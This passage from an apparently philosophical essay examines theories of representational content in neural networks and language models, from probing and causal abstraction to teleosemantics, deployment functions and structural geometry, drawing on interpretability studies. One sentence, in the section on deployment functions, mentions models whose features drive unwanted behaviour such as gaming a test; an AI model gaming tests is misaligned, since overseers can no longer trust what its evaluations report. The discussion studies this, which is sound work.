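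Later studies have repeatedly found a gap between what probes can decode and what models use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, which open bracket had to be closed next, and a measure of distance. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but blocking the models' attention to the open bracket made their performance collapse. Blocking attention is a different and perhaps harsher intervention than deleting a direction. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one.

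Later computation can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the models' answers, though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately, but patching had no effect. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give one reason why used information can be hard to detect. Their network learned to classify its inputs by both a simple feature and a complex one, and did so perfectly on new examples. The simple feature accounted for over half the variance in the last hidden layer, and the complex one for about 5%. A method that looks for the largest patterns would probably miss the complex feature, even though the network computes it just as reliably.

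A change in the output after an intervention shows that a component matters, but not what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. The size of the change can also mislead, because later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

### Content from functional role

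In all these experiments, the researchers chose a candidate content in advance and tested whether it mattered. Functional-role theory is more ambitious because it derives the content from the vehicle's causes, effects and links to other vehicles. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed influential versions in the 1970s and 1980s. The theory works best for logical words. Roughly, a symbol that joins two claims means *and* if a thinker is disposed to infer the joined claim from the two separate claims, and each separate claim from the joined one.

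Suppose that whenever the dog unit fires, later layers make "leash", "kennel" and "puppy" more likely. The information the unit carries supports the content *dog or wolf*, but its effects are appropriate only to dogs. This is a reason to say that the unit represents dogs and that it misrepresents when it fires for wolves.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that a model's internal states could have meaning through their relations to one another, without a direct link to objects. On this view, we can learn what the states mean only from how they are related, not from the model's architecture or training objective.

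It is hard to say which causes and effects belong to the role. If all of them do, then firing on wolves is part of the dog unit's role and no longer counts as a mistake. A related difficulty is holism. The role of a "dog" vehicle depends on its links to vehicles for barking, pets and Labradors, and their roles depend on further links. If every link counts, then fine-tuning a model on veterinary records might alter the content of its direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and two models would almost never represent the same thing. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this objection against the theory in general. A defender can count only some links, but then has to explain which ones. A defender can also accept that contents are only similar across models. But roles are similar when they have similar links to vehicles with similar content, so explaining similarity of content by similarity of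 role may be circular.

A vehicle's role also doesn't seem to determine what the vehicle refers to. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants' thoughts about that liquid could play the same internal role as our thoughts about water, yet be about something else. Block responded by adding a second component of content that links the role to the world. Harman counted perception and action as part of the role, so the role already extended outside the head. Both responses rely on connections to the world, and a model trained only on text has fewer of these because its inputs and outputs are tokens.

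### Inheriting content from an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the notion of a role much more exact. They do not claim that role is all there is to content. Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The account goes as follows:

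1. Write the proposed algorithm as a causal model. Its inputs are *A*₁ and *A*₂ for the shapes and *A*₃ and *A*₄ for the faces. *B*₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 otherwise, *B*₂ does the same for the faces, and the answer *C* is 1 (yes) if *B*₁ equals *B*₂.
2. Match each variable to part of the network. In a small hand-built network with inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, two hidden units compute *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃). These are equal only when the faces match, so together they correspond to *B*₂.
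3. Intervene on both. If the shapes match and the faces differ, the network answers no. Replace *h*₃ and *h*₄ with their values from a run in which the faces matched, and it answers yes. The algorithm does the same when we set *B*₂ to 1.
4. If the network and the algorithm agree under all the interventions that the matching covers, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.
5. The hidden units then inherit the content of *B*₂, so *h*₃ and *h*₄ together represent that the two faces have the same expression.

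The requirement in step 4 can be written as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω converts *i* into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ converts the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

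In trained networks, variables rarely match groups of units so neatly. In earlier work on a network that had learned this task, Geiger and collaborators could not find such a match. They succeeded after rotating a layer's activation space, so the vehicles were directions or sets of directions.

The account takes the content of the inputs and outputs as given and uses it to determine the content of the states in between. Nothing in the algorithm makes *A*₃ and *A*₄ about faces. If they stood for arrows instead, *B*₂ would represent that two arrows point the same way.

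Misrepresentation is harder to account for. Suppose a network follows the algorithm, except that one pair of different faces puts it into the state for matching faces, and it answers wrongly. We would like to say that it misrepresented the faces, but a second algorithm, whose variable means *the faces match, or they are this particular pair*, describes the network perfectly and attributes no misrepresentation to it. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first algorithm may still explain more, because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as something to correct. If so, content depends on a reason to prefer the less accurate description, which the causal relations alone don't provide.

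A 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues poses a more general threat. It shows that if we allow any translation between activations and variables, then under fairly weak assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, rules out many of the contrived cases, but researchers disagree about whether that limit is right. Geiger and colleagues accept the broad definition of implementation and instead restrict what counts as a good explanation, which should predict what happens on new inputs. If a child succeeds with faces but fails when arrows replace them, despite being able to tell up from down, then the child's internal state never represented sameness in general. I think this is the right kind of test, though it considers more than the role a state plays on the inputs already studied.

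### What use leaves open

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a feature of the world or of the input if four conditions hold. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

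The last condition excludes information that a system carries but doesn't use. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver navigating with the map uses only the information about streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Similarly, if a direction represents parts of speech, deleting it should make parts of speech harder for the model to identify. If the model instead loses the ability to tell dogs from horses, it was using the direction for something else. BERT's substitution of "rotate" for "and" fits this requirement better than a fall in accuracy alone would, because it replaces a conjunction with a verb.

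Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. A driver who consistently holds the map upside down will get lost, but still has a map. Yetman also leaves out Harding's condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent, because a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right still works well for a driver who stays on them. These cases show that a driver can fail with an accurate map and succeed with an inaccurate one. They don't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it, and the second map does misrepresent most of Toronto.

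We have to choose a candidate feature before we can apply the conditions. For the dog unit, it could be *dog* or *dog or wolf*, and behaviour related to one is often related to the other. Similarly, *Use and usability* concludes that finding the brain activity that triggers the frog's snapping has not settled what that activity represents. Causal influence alone isn't enough for content either, since a stroke could change how the frog hunts without representing anything.

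Yetman's best example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from its activations whether each square was empty or held by the current player or the opponent. When they added a vector that switched a square from one player to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to match what was legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information and the vehicle has a role suited to its proposed content. But the predictions would change in the same way whether the vehicle represented a piece on a board or a pattern in a list of moves. Yetman explicitly leaves that choice open, along with the question of what determines content in language models.

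## Functions acquired in training or deployment

Teleosemantics uses the idea of function to explain how a representation can be wrong. We can say that a heart has failed when it stops beating because its function is still to pump blood. Similarly, a unit whose function is to indicate dogs fails whenever it responds to a wolf, however regularly it does so. Correlations and causal roles could not supply this standard, because they are only facts about what the unit does.

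Most teleosemantic theories rely on etiological functions. According to *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a component's etiological function is the effect that led selection to favour earlier components of its type. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its natural habitat these are often flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. Its visual system produces an internal state that triggers the snap. Whether the frog makes a mistake about the pellet depends on what that state represents.

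Ruth Millikan's theory emphasises the consumer, which here is the motor system:

1. Find the consumer's function. Ancestral frogs survived because their prey-catching systems fed them, so the function is to provide food.
2. Look at the past occasions on which the consumer did this and so helped frogs to survive.
3. Ask what the visual state had to correspond to on those occasions for snapping to succeed.

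The frog's state represents *frog food here, now* because frogs benefited when it matched food, so it is wrong about the pellet. It only had to match food often enough for frogs to benefit, even if it was not a reliable sign of food.

Karen Neander's theory bases content on the functions of the system that produces the state, which here is the visual system. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. Selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents something small, dark and moving, and it is correct when the frog sees a pellet that fits that description. The state can still be wrong, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. Neander answers the distality problem by arguing that selection favoured responding to certain patterns of light as a means of responding to objects,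 and not the reverse, so the state represents the object.

Shea's account does not rely on a division between producers and consumers. He begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilised these outcomes. Internal states get their content from the correlations or structural correspondences that the system exploits to produce them. Getting food is a plausible task function for a frog, and the state's correlation with food helps explain how the frog gets it, so Shea's account seems closer to Millikan's in this case.

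Producer-based and consumer-based theories can assign very different contents to the same state. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy the sight of red. This draws them uphill every morning, away from predators in the valley, so kimu with this taste survive. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu represents the absence of predators, even though a kimu would join a crowd of predators around a red flag. Similarly, suppose a unit in a network responds to mentions of collars, and later layers use it to predict "leash" and "kennel", which works because most collars in the training text are on dogs. On a consumer-based theory the unit represents dogs, so it is wrong when it responds to a cat's collar, whereas on a producer-based theory it represents collars and the same response is correct.

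The training history of the dog unit discussed earlier can distinguish the content *dog* from *dog or wolf*, which counts of its firings could not. Suppose that during training, the unit's firing lowered the prediction loss by 0.5 on each of 900 dog inputs and raised it by 0.2 on each of 90 wolf inputs. Its firing then lowered the loss by 450 in total on dogs and raised it by 18 on wolves. Training kept the unit because its firing on dogs lowered the loss, despite the increase on wolves, so we can call the wolf firings errors without appealing to how common they were. If firing at wolves had lowered the loss too, *dog or wolf* would be the better candidate.

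This reasoning can make the content too specific. The unit probably also raised the loss on some dogs, such as those in sentences that ended oddly. If we exclude every case where the unit didn't help, the content narrows to *dog in a sentence that continues as expected*. Millikan's critics raise the same problem for the frog. An infected fly does the frog no good, but *food that is not infected* seems too specific. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of tracking uninfected food only if it were sensitive to signs of infection.

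### Whether training is selection

All this assumes that training gives components functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion. For the dog unit, the argument is roughly:

1. If a selection process retains a component because of something the component does, then doing that is its function.
2. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, is a selection process.
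3. Gradient descent retained the unit because its firing indicated dogs.
4. Therefore the unit has the function of indicating dogs.
5. A unit with this function represents dogs, and misrepresents when it fires without one.

Gradient descent repeatedly replaces the weights *θ* with

*θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

where *L* is the loss on a batch of training data, the gradient ∇*L* measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and *η* sets the size of the step.

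In evolution, mutations arise at random and many organisms with harmful ones die. In training, the algorithm calculates which small change to the network would reduce the loss and makes it, so the worse alternatives never exist. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still classifies gradient descent as selection, while acknowledging the objection that the gradient biases the variation. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in the random starting weights, where training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the changes are directed but think this doesn't matter, because any such optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

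A ball rolling into a valley follows a gradient towards a minimum, but it hasn't malfunctioned if it gets stuck on a ledge, so following a gradient can't be quite enough to give something a function. Training is different because the gradient for each weight depends on how that weight affected the network's outputs and how good those outputs were. A component that survives training therefore often does so because of its effects, which is the main thing an etiological theory of function needs. Justin Garson counts differential retention without reproduction as selection, which would cover a brain that keeps some connections and loses others. Shea counts learning as a source of functions. If selection requires competition between actual variants, gradient descent isn't selection, but the argument could be rewritten in terms of stabilisation by feedback.

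Training can still maintain a weight that already works well, even when the weight receives almost no gradient. If an update on recipes weakened the dog unit, later batches about dogs would tend to restore it. Similarly, a trait that every member of a species shares can keep its function because selection still removes harmful mutations.

It is harder to say when the unit's content begins. A few random weights might make the unit respond slightly more to dogs than to other things before any update has reinforced them, when they have no function yet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states in systems that already use them to guide behaviour, and was not designed to explain how such states arise.

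### Whether training selected the feature

Even if training is selection, it may not have selected the dog unit for indicating dogs. Gradient descent changes weights, but the proposed representation is an activation. Goldstein and Levinstein attribute functions to configurations of weights and content to activations, so they need a link between the two. Millikan offers one by allowing new items to derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. The weights might have the function of producing a certain activation when there is a dog, and the activation would then derive its function from the weights.

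Gradient descent does at least assign credit finely. Natural selection acts on whole frogs, whereas each weight in a network gets its own entry in the gradient. But many weights jointly produce a direction, and each of them may also help to produce others. An SAE latent complicates things further, because it has a training history of its own. Whether the language model's training favoured the same direction is a separate question. (If the model has random weights, there was no such training, so on an etiological theory its latents represent nothing.)

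To investigate why a feature emerged, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a way to divide the training gradient for a feature at a given layer and token into three parts. The direct part comes from using the feature to predict the next token. The pre-cached part comes from using it, through attention, to predict later tokens. The shared part comes from every path that bypasses the activation vector containing the feature. This part can still affect the feature because the network uses the same weights at every position.

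Researchers used probes to find a direction for each square in a version of Othello-GPT. They then repeated the training with the same random seed and data order, and at each step they estimated how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final value. Some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next, so a model that only needed to predict the next move could ignore them.

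| Part of the gradient | Influence on squares that matter for the next move (95% interval) | Influence on squares that don't (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part had no detectable influence on the irrelevant squares, but the other two parts did, and the model learned these squares too, though less well. These features are not all by-products, since a pre-cached feature is useful later. The shared part is harder to interpret. If the weights encode a square now because encoding it helped at other positions, the feature can have a function here, just as a heart has its function because of what other hearts did. But the shared part also includes gradients from predictions that had nothing to do with that square.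 If those gradients produced the feature, it would be a by-product, like the heart's thumping. The method does not distinguish between these two cases.

By-products seem common enough to worry about. In experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, networks kept information about tense even when their task did not require it. On an etiological theory, training on that task gave the information no function. The information might have acquired one in the earlier training that produced the word vectors, so whether it has a function depends on which training history counts.

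Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories, in some cases blocking the pre-cached gradients. Blocking them raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but made little difference to how well probes could read parts of speech, which suggests that those features arose without any benefit to later tokens. Retraining Gemma 2 would have taken too much compute, so they ablated SAE latents and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. This comparison approximates the balance of influences near the end of training but doesn't show what it was earlier. The same difficulty would arise in establishing the etiological function of the Golden Gate Bridge direction.

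Knowing which predictions led training to favour a feature doesn't determine what the feature was favoured for indicating. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case for content about the world is strongest in fine-tuning for factual accuracy and more tentative for text prediction alone. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues instead that pre-training yields representations only of co-occurrence statistics. Millikan objects more fundamentally to saying that a component was selected for indicating anything, because indication depends on what caused the component's activity, whereas selection acts on effects. On her view, it is better to ask what that activity had to correspond to for later layers to use it well.

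### Chance, copies and new uses

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself that forms by coincidence. Swampman would fool Davidson's friends and family. But none of his parts has a history of selection, so etiological theories imply that his brain states have no functions and represent nothing, which many people find absurd.

The equivalent for a network is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained model. This won't happen, since the odds for a model with 70 million 16-bit weights are one in 2 to the power of 1.12 billion. But if it did, every probing, ablation and patching experiment would give the same results on both networks. If only the trained one has content, those experiments can't establish content without some knowledge of where the weights came from.

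Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is wrong, just as it would be wrong to call the liquid on Putnam's imagined planet water. David Papineau says his theory concerns what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible exception does not count against it. Others give up the historical account of function. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait's function depends on what would contribute to an organism's fitness.

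Denying content to the chance-built network is probably easier than denying it to Swampman. Swampman is a persuasive example partly because he would seem to be conscious, and it is hard to suppose that something looks red to him while denying that any of his states are about anything. We don't have to suppose anything like this about a direction in a network. But if a chance-built copy of BERT rejected the sentence about waltzes, we would still want to explain its error in the same way as BERT's own, whereas an etiological theorist has to say that the copy performed the same computation without misrepresenting anything.

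Landau and Keren see Shea's account as a useful response because it relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier theories. Contributing to a system's own survival can stabilise a function, so Swampman could begin to acquire functions by keeping himself alive. A network built by chance has no comparable way to survive, but if people kept it because it worked, that might count as the kind of retention Garson describes.

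An ordinary copy of a trained network is much less of a problem for the theory. The copy has its weights because the original had them, and training gave the original those weights because of their effects. The copy can therefore inherit functions from the original, much as a frog inherits them from its ancestors. This matters for the theory because the network that answers a user's question is normally a copy of the one that training produced.

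New uses are harder to account for. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine SmartCredit, a network that learns to match the credit scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same starting network could have learned to assess political affiliation, so its starting point does not settle what its outputs are about. But people can also change what a network is for without retraining it. Suppose an insurer uses the model with the dog unit to flag farmers' reports of attacks by dogs or wolves, and the unit's firing triggers the flag. On an etiological theory, the unit still has the function of indicating dogs, so it misrepresents a wolf each time it fires in response to one, even though the insurer wants those reports flagged too.

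Penguin flippers are an analogous case in biology, because they descend from limbs that evolved for flight. Some philosophers therefore tie function to recent selection. On this view, fine-tuning could override the functions a network acquired in pre-training, but the view doesn't resolve the insurer's case, because the insurer never changed the network's weights.

### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that functions in AI systems come from people's purposes. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component's deployment function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

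According to the abstract, a component can have a function even if its makers don't know what it does, as long as it contributes to something they want from the whole. The example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. Forming the plates contributed to that, so it was the minerals' function. The example is meant to answer the objection that engineers don't know what most components of a neural network do, and so can't intend them to do it.

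On this account, the dog unit in the insurer's system has the function of indicating *dog or wolf*, so it is correct when it fires for a wolf. If a pet adoption agency uses a copy of the same model to find advertisements for dogs, the unit in that copy represents dogs and misrepresents when it fires for a wolf. The chance-built network would have content as soon as someone put it to use. According to the abstract, this suits interpretability research, which usually aims to explain how a model performs the tasks we use it for now, regardless of what its training may have favoured.

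The theory presupposes that the insurer's intentions are about dogs and wolves, so it can't explain how anything comes to have content in the first place. That is acceptable for a theory of artefacts if another theory covers people. A more serious problem is that a component must be able to fail at its function, but if it has a function only when it contributes, a unit that misses a wolf has no function at that moment and so makes no mistake. The abstract avoids this by describing malfunction as failure to make a component's characteristic contribution, but we would need to know which contributions are characteristic. The unit's past or usual behaviour could settle that, though this brings back some of the history or statistics the theory was meant to avoid.

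Basing content on deployment functions also creates a problem for some interpretability research. Researchers often look for features behind unwanted behaviour, such as gaming a test. Such a feature may contribute nothing to the purposes for which people deploy the model. It would then have no deployment function and therefore, on this theory, no content. On an etiological theory, the feature can still have content if training rewarded the behaviour.

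### Content from future corrections

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, defines a representation's content by what the system is likely to learn next. The content in a given environment is whatever properly functioning error-correction learning would probably revise the representation to indicate better, "if it is revised at all". For example, Buckner's daughter called a tiger at the zoo a big kitty. She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so an earlier period of perfect discrimination could not explain why this was a mistake. On Buckner's theory, her representation already meant *cat* because she was likely to learn the difference.

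The child does not need to know where her learning will end up. If she mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck, she expects it to quack, and its silence is evidence of an error. Her representation then changes in ways that make such errors less likely. Frogs that keep snapping at pellets despite repeatedly getting no food do not represent flies in this sense. Buckner attributes only a simpler kind of content to them.

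Buckner excludes supervised learning as a source of this content because whoever supplies the labels already does what the theory is supposed to explain. Next-token prediction is more promising because the text itself provides the correction. During training, the dog unit represents dogs if further training would probably stop it from firing at wolves. This condition is unusually testable for a theory of content. A researcher could resume training several times from a saved copy and see whether the unit fires less at wolves.

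Once the developer freezes the weights, the unit seems to lose the content it had the day before, because it will go on firing at wolves indefinitely, much as the frog goes on snapping at pellets. A defender could reply that the theory only concerns how the unit would change if it were revised. But someone would then have to choose the data. More ordinary text might teach the unit to ignore wolves, while the insurer's reports might teach it to respond to them more strongly, and nothing in the frozen network determines which to use. Buckner also does not credit the frog with representing flies just because we could imagine giving it a better learning mechanism. A language model can respond to a correction within a conversation, but its weights stay the same, and it can make the same mistake in the next conversation.

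## Geometry that mirrors what it represents

The theories so far mostly assign content to one vehicle at a time. On a map, however, which town a dot stands for depends partly on where the other dots are. According to structural theories, a set of internal states can likewise represent a set of things partly because relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Philosophers call this kind of mapping a structural correspondence. The idea is attractive for language models because a model trained only on text has no direct contact with Oslo or Rome, but the relation between its activations for the two names could still match the relation between the cities.

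### Four cities and four vectors

Suppose that a small network produces these activation vectors for the names of four cities:

| City | Latitude | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 59.9° N | (9, 3) |
| Berlin | 52.5° N | (7, 5) |
| Rome | 41.9° N | (4, 2) |
| Tunis | 36.8° N | (3, 1) |

The first entries get smaller as we go south. If *f* is the mapping from cities to vectors, then for any two cities *a* and *b*:

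if *a* is at least as far north as *b*, the first entry of *f*(*a*) is at least as large as the first entry of *f*(*b*)

A mapping that preserves a relation in this way is a homomorphism. It is also an isomorphism if it pairs cities and vectors one to one and preserves the relation in both directions, as this one does. Anyone who compares the vectors' first entries can work out that Oslo is north of Rome, even if nobody recorded that fact separately.

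Isomorphism is usually too strict a requirement. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley describes a thermometer whose column moves only in one-centimetre steps. The column has 101 possible heights between 0 and 100 cm, so many temperatures must share a height, but a higher temperature never produces a lower column. A network could likewise give two neighbouring villages the same vector and still preserve the order of latitudes.

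### Too many mappings

Homomorphisms are easy to find, because we can assign the four vectors to the cities in any of the 24 possible ways and then define a new relation that holds between two vectors whenever the first one's city is at least as far north as the second one's. Each assignment preserves the order of latitudes by definition. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made this kind of objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know the physical world only through its structure. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure we like under some relation. If structural correspondence were sufficient for representation, our four vectors would represent any four things.

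Maley excludes relations invented for the purpose by requiring a natural relation, one that follows the ordering of a magnitude, as *taller than* and *warmer than* do. This rules out the shuffled mappings but leaves many others. The second entries in the table preserve alphabetical order, and the first entries preserve the order of the cities by how cold they are as well as by how far north they are.

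The problem is worse in a real model. Activation vectors in Meta's language model Llama-2-7B have 4,096 entries. If none of the four cities' vectors is a weighted sum of the others, then for each of the 24 possible orders there is a direction along which the vectors have that order, and *further along this direction* is a natural enough relation. A linear probe can fit up to 4,096 such vectors to any latitudes, real or invented, so its success is informative only on cities outside its training data. Maley accepts that even natural homomorphisms are easy to find. The account explains what makes a representation structural, but not what makes something a representation in the first place.

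### What it takes to exploit a correspondence

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it. This involves two conditions, which Williams adapts from Shea:

- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing responds to the relation among the vehicles. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and we could map their hues onto something in the environment, but it is very unlikely that anything in the brain responds to differences in hue.
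- **Success relevance:** how well the system does its task depends on how closely the internal relation matches the target. Distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its own patterns, the match with the asteroids does nothing to explain how it catches flies.

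Success relevance could help decide whether the first entries in the table represent latitude or coldness. Quito is almost on the equator, but so high up that it is cooler than Tunis. We could set the first entry of Quito's vector below that of Tunis, to match latitude, or above it, to match coldness, and see which improves the network's answers. Williams proposes this kind of experiment to compare the effects of matching the world and matching the statistics of text. We would need to know what counts as success. For a model trained only to predict text, that may be a probable word rather than a true answer.

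### Colours, places and capitals

Much of the evidence concerns only the correspondence itself. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues gave colour terms to three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). They compared the activations with CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for colours, to see whether terms for similar colours produced similar activations. They found a modest but statistically significant correspondence.

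Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported a much closer match in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They fed names to Llama-2 and Pythia models and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token of each name. Their data included 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. For names the probes were not trained on, the Llama-2 probes explained 88–91% of the variance in coordinates and 79–84% of the variance in year of death.

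These percentages do not show which relations the activations preserve. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with Llama-2-7B and found that the probe explained 88% of the variance in latitude and in longitude. But simply guessing the average position of each place's country would explain 96% and 97%. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death was 0.12. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data, its predictions for them were worse than guessing their average position. The correspondence is therefore mostly between countries, or between centuries, and it would be a stretch to say that the model has a map of the towns in France. (Word vectors learned from co-occurrence alone recover much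 of the same arrangement, so its target may be text and not the world.)

A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues came closer to testing success relevance. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activation for a city towards or away from the value that the probe implied for its true coordinates. Pushing it away made the models significantly worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only a little. Williams points out that the experiment varied only how well the activations matched real geography, so it could not test whether that match matters more than a match with word statistics.

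The experiment also does not show whether the models used any relation between cities. Shea's *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* distinguishes structural representation from mere organisation, in which similar vehicles have similar contents but the relations between vehicles represent nothing. For example, a honeybee waggles more when nectar is further away, so similar dances represent similar distances. But the bees that follow a dance respond only to that dance, not to its relation to other dances.

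Place cells in a rat's brain are plausibly a case of structural representation. When the rat is planning a route, these cells can fire in chains that correspond to possible paths, and the rat can pick the shortest path by picking the shortest chain. One cell activating another then represents that two places are close together. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, changed the activation for one city at a time. They would have gotten the same result if later layers simply read the location from that activation, as a bee reads a single dance.

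Williams finds better evidence of sensitivity to relations in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models a prompt stating that Paris is the capital of France and asking for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activation that changed the answer it was about to give from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector when the model was about to name another country, and "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases. Often it raised the capital's rank among the possible next tokens without making it the answer. Failures were less common for some other relations, such as turning verbs into the past tense.

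This suggests that adding one vector can take the model from many countries to their capitals. It is less clear that the model responds to a relation between two vectors, because the added vector may work more like an instruction to name the capital. Williams suggests that the model might compute the difference between its vectors for France and Paris and apply it to Poland, but acknowledges that this goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

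### Circles and other curves

Recent work has looked beyond straight directions. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from the statistics of text. They assume that how often two months occur near each other, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them. They then prove that word vectors learned from these statistics have components proportional to

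*a*₁cos *θ*, *a*₁sin *θ*, *a*₂cos 2*θ*, *a*₂sin 2*θ*, …

where *θ* is the month's angle on a twelve-month dial. The amplitudes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on get smaller, so the first two components trace a circle and the others add ripples to it. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations from a large language model both fit the prediction well. In word vectors of moderate size, the circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of months with one another. Words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to recover the order.

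The circle is therefore no coincidence, but its structure alone can't make a point represent January rather than July. If the months are evenly spaced, moving every month one place round the circle leaves all the distances between them the same. Counting reflections, there are 24 ways to assign the months to the points without changing any distance. Something else must determine which month a point represents, such as the fact that the word "January" produces the activation, which is the kind of fact that causal and informational theories appeal to.

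In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of such curves affects a model's answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's output probabilities, which were highest for the correct day, with most of the remainder on neighbouring days. They repeated this for months, letters and ages, and measured how well distances between activations predicted distances along the output curve.

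| Concept | Correlation, activation distances along the curve | Correlation, activation distances in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on a path from one answer to another. When the path followed the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order. When the path was straight, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more probable than any one day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that steering in a straight line pushed a model's predictions away from the target distribution, while steering along a curve kept them closer to it.

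These interventions show that an activation's position on the curve affects the output, but they are weaker evidence that the curve represents the week. Wurgaft and colleagues compared activations with the model's own outputs rather than with the calendar, and they took the activations from layer 28 of 32, where the model may already have computed its answer. They also set one activation at a time, so later layers may have processed each one by itself, as bees do with dances.

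### Attention and the format of a representation

Attention is the clearest case of a transformer using relations between vectors. At each token, an attention head computes a query vector *q* and compares it with a key vector *k* from each token it can attend to:

score = *q* · *k* / √*d*

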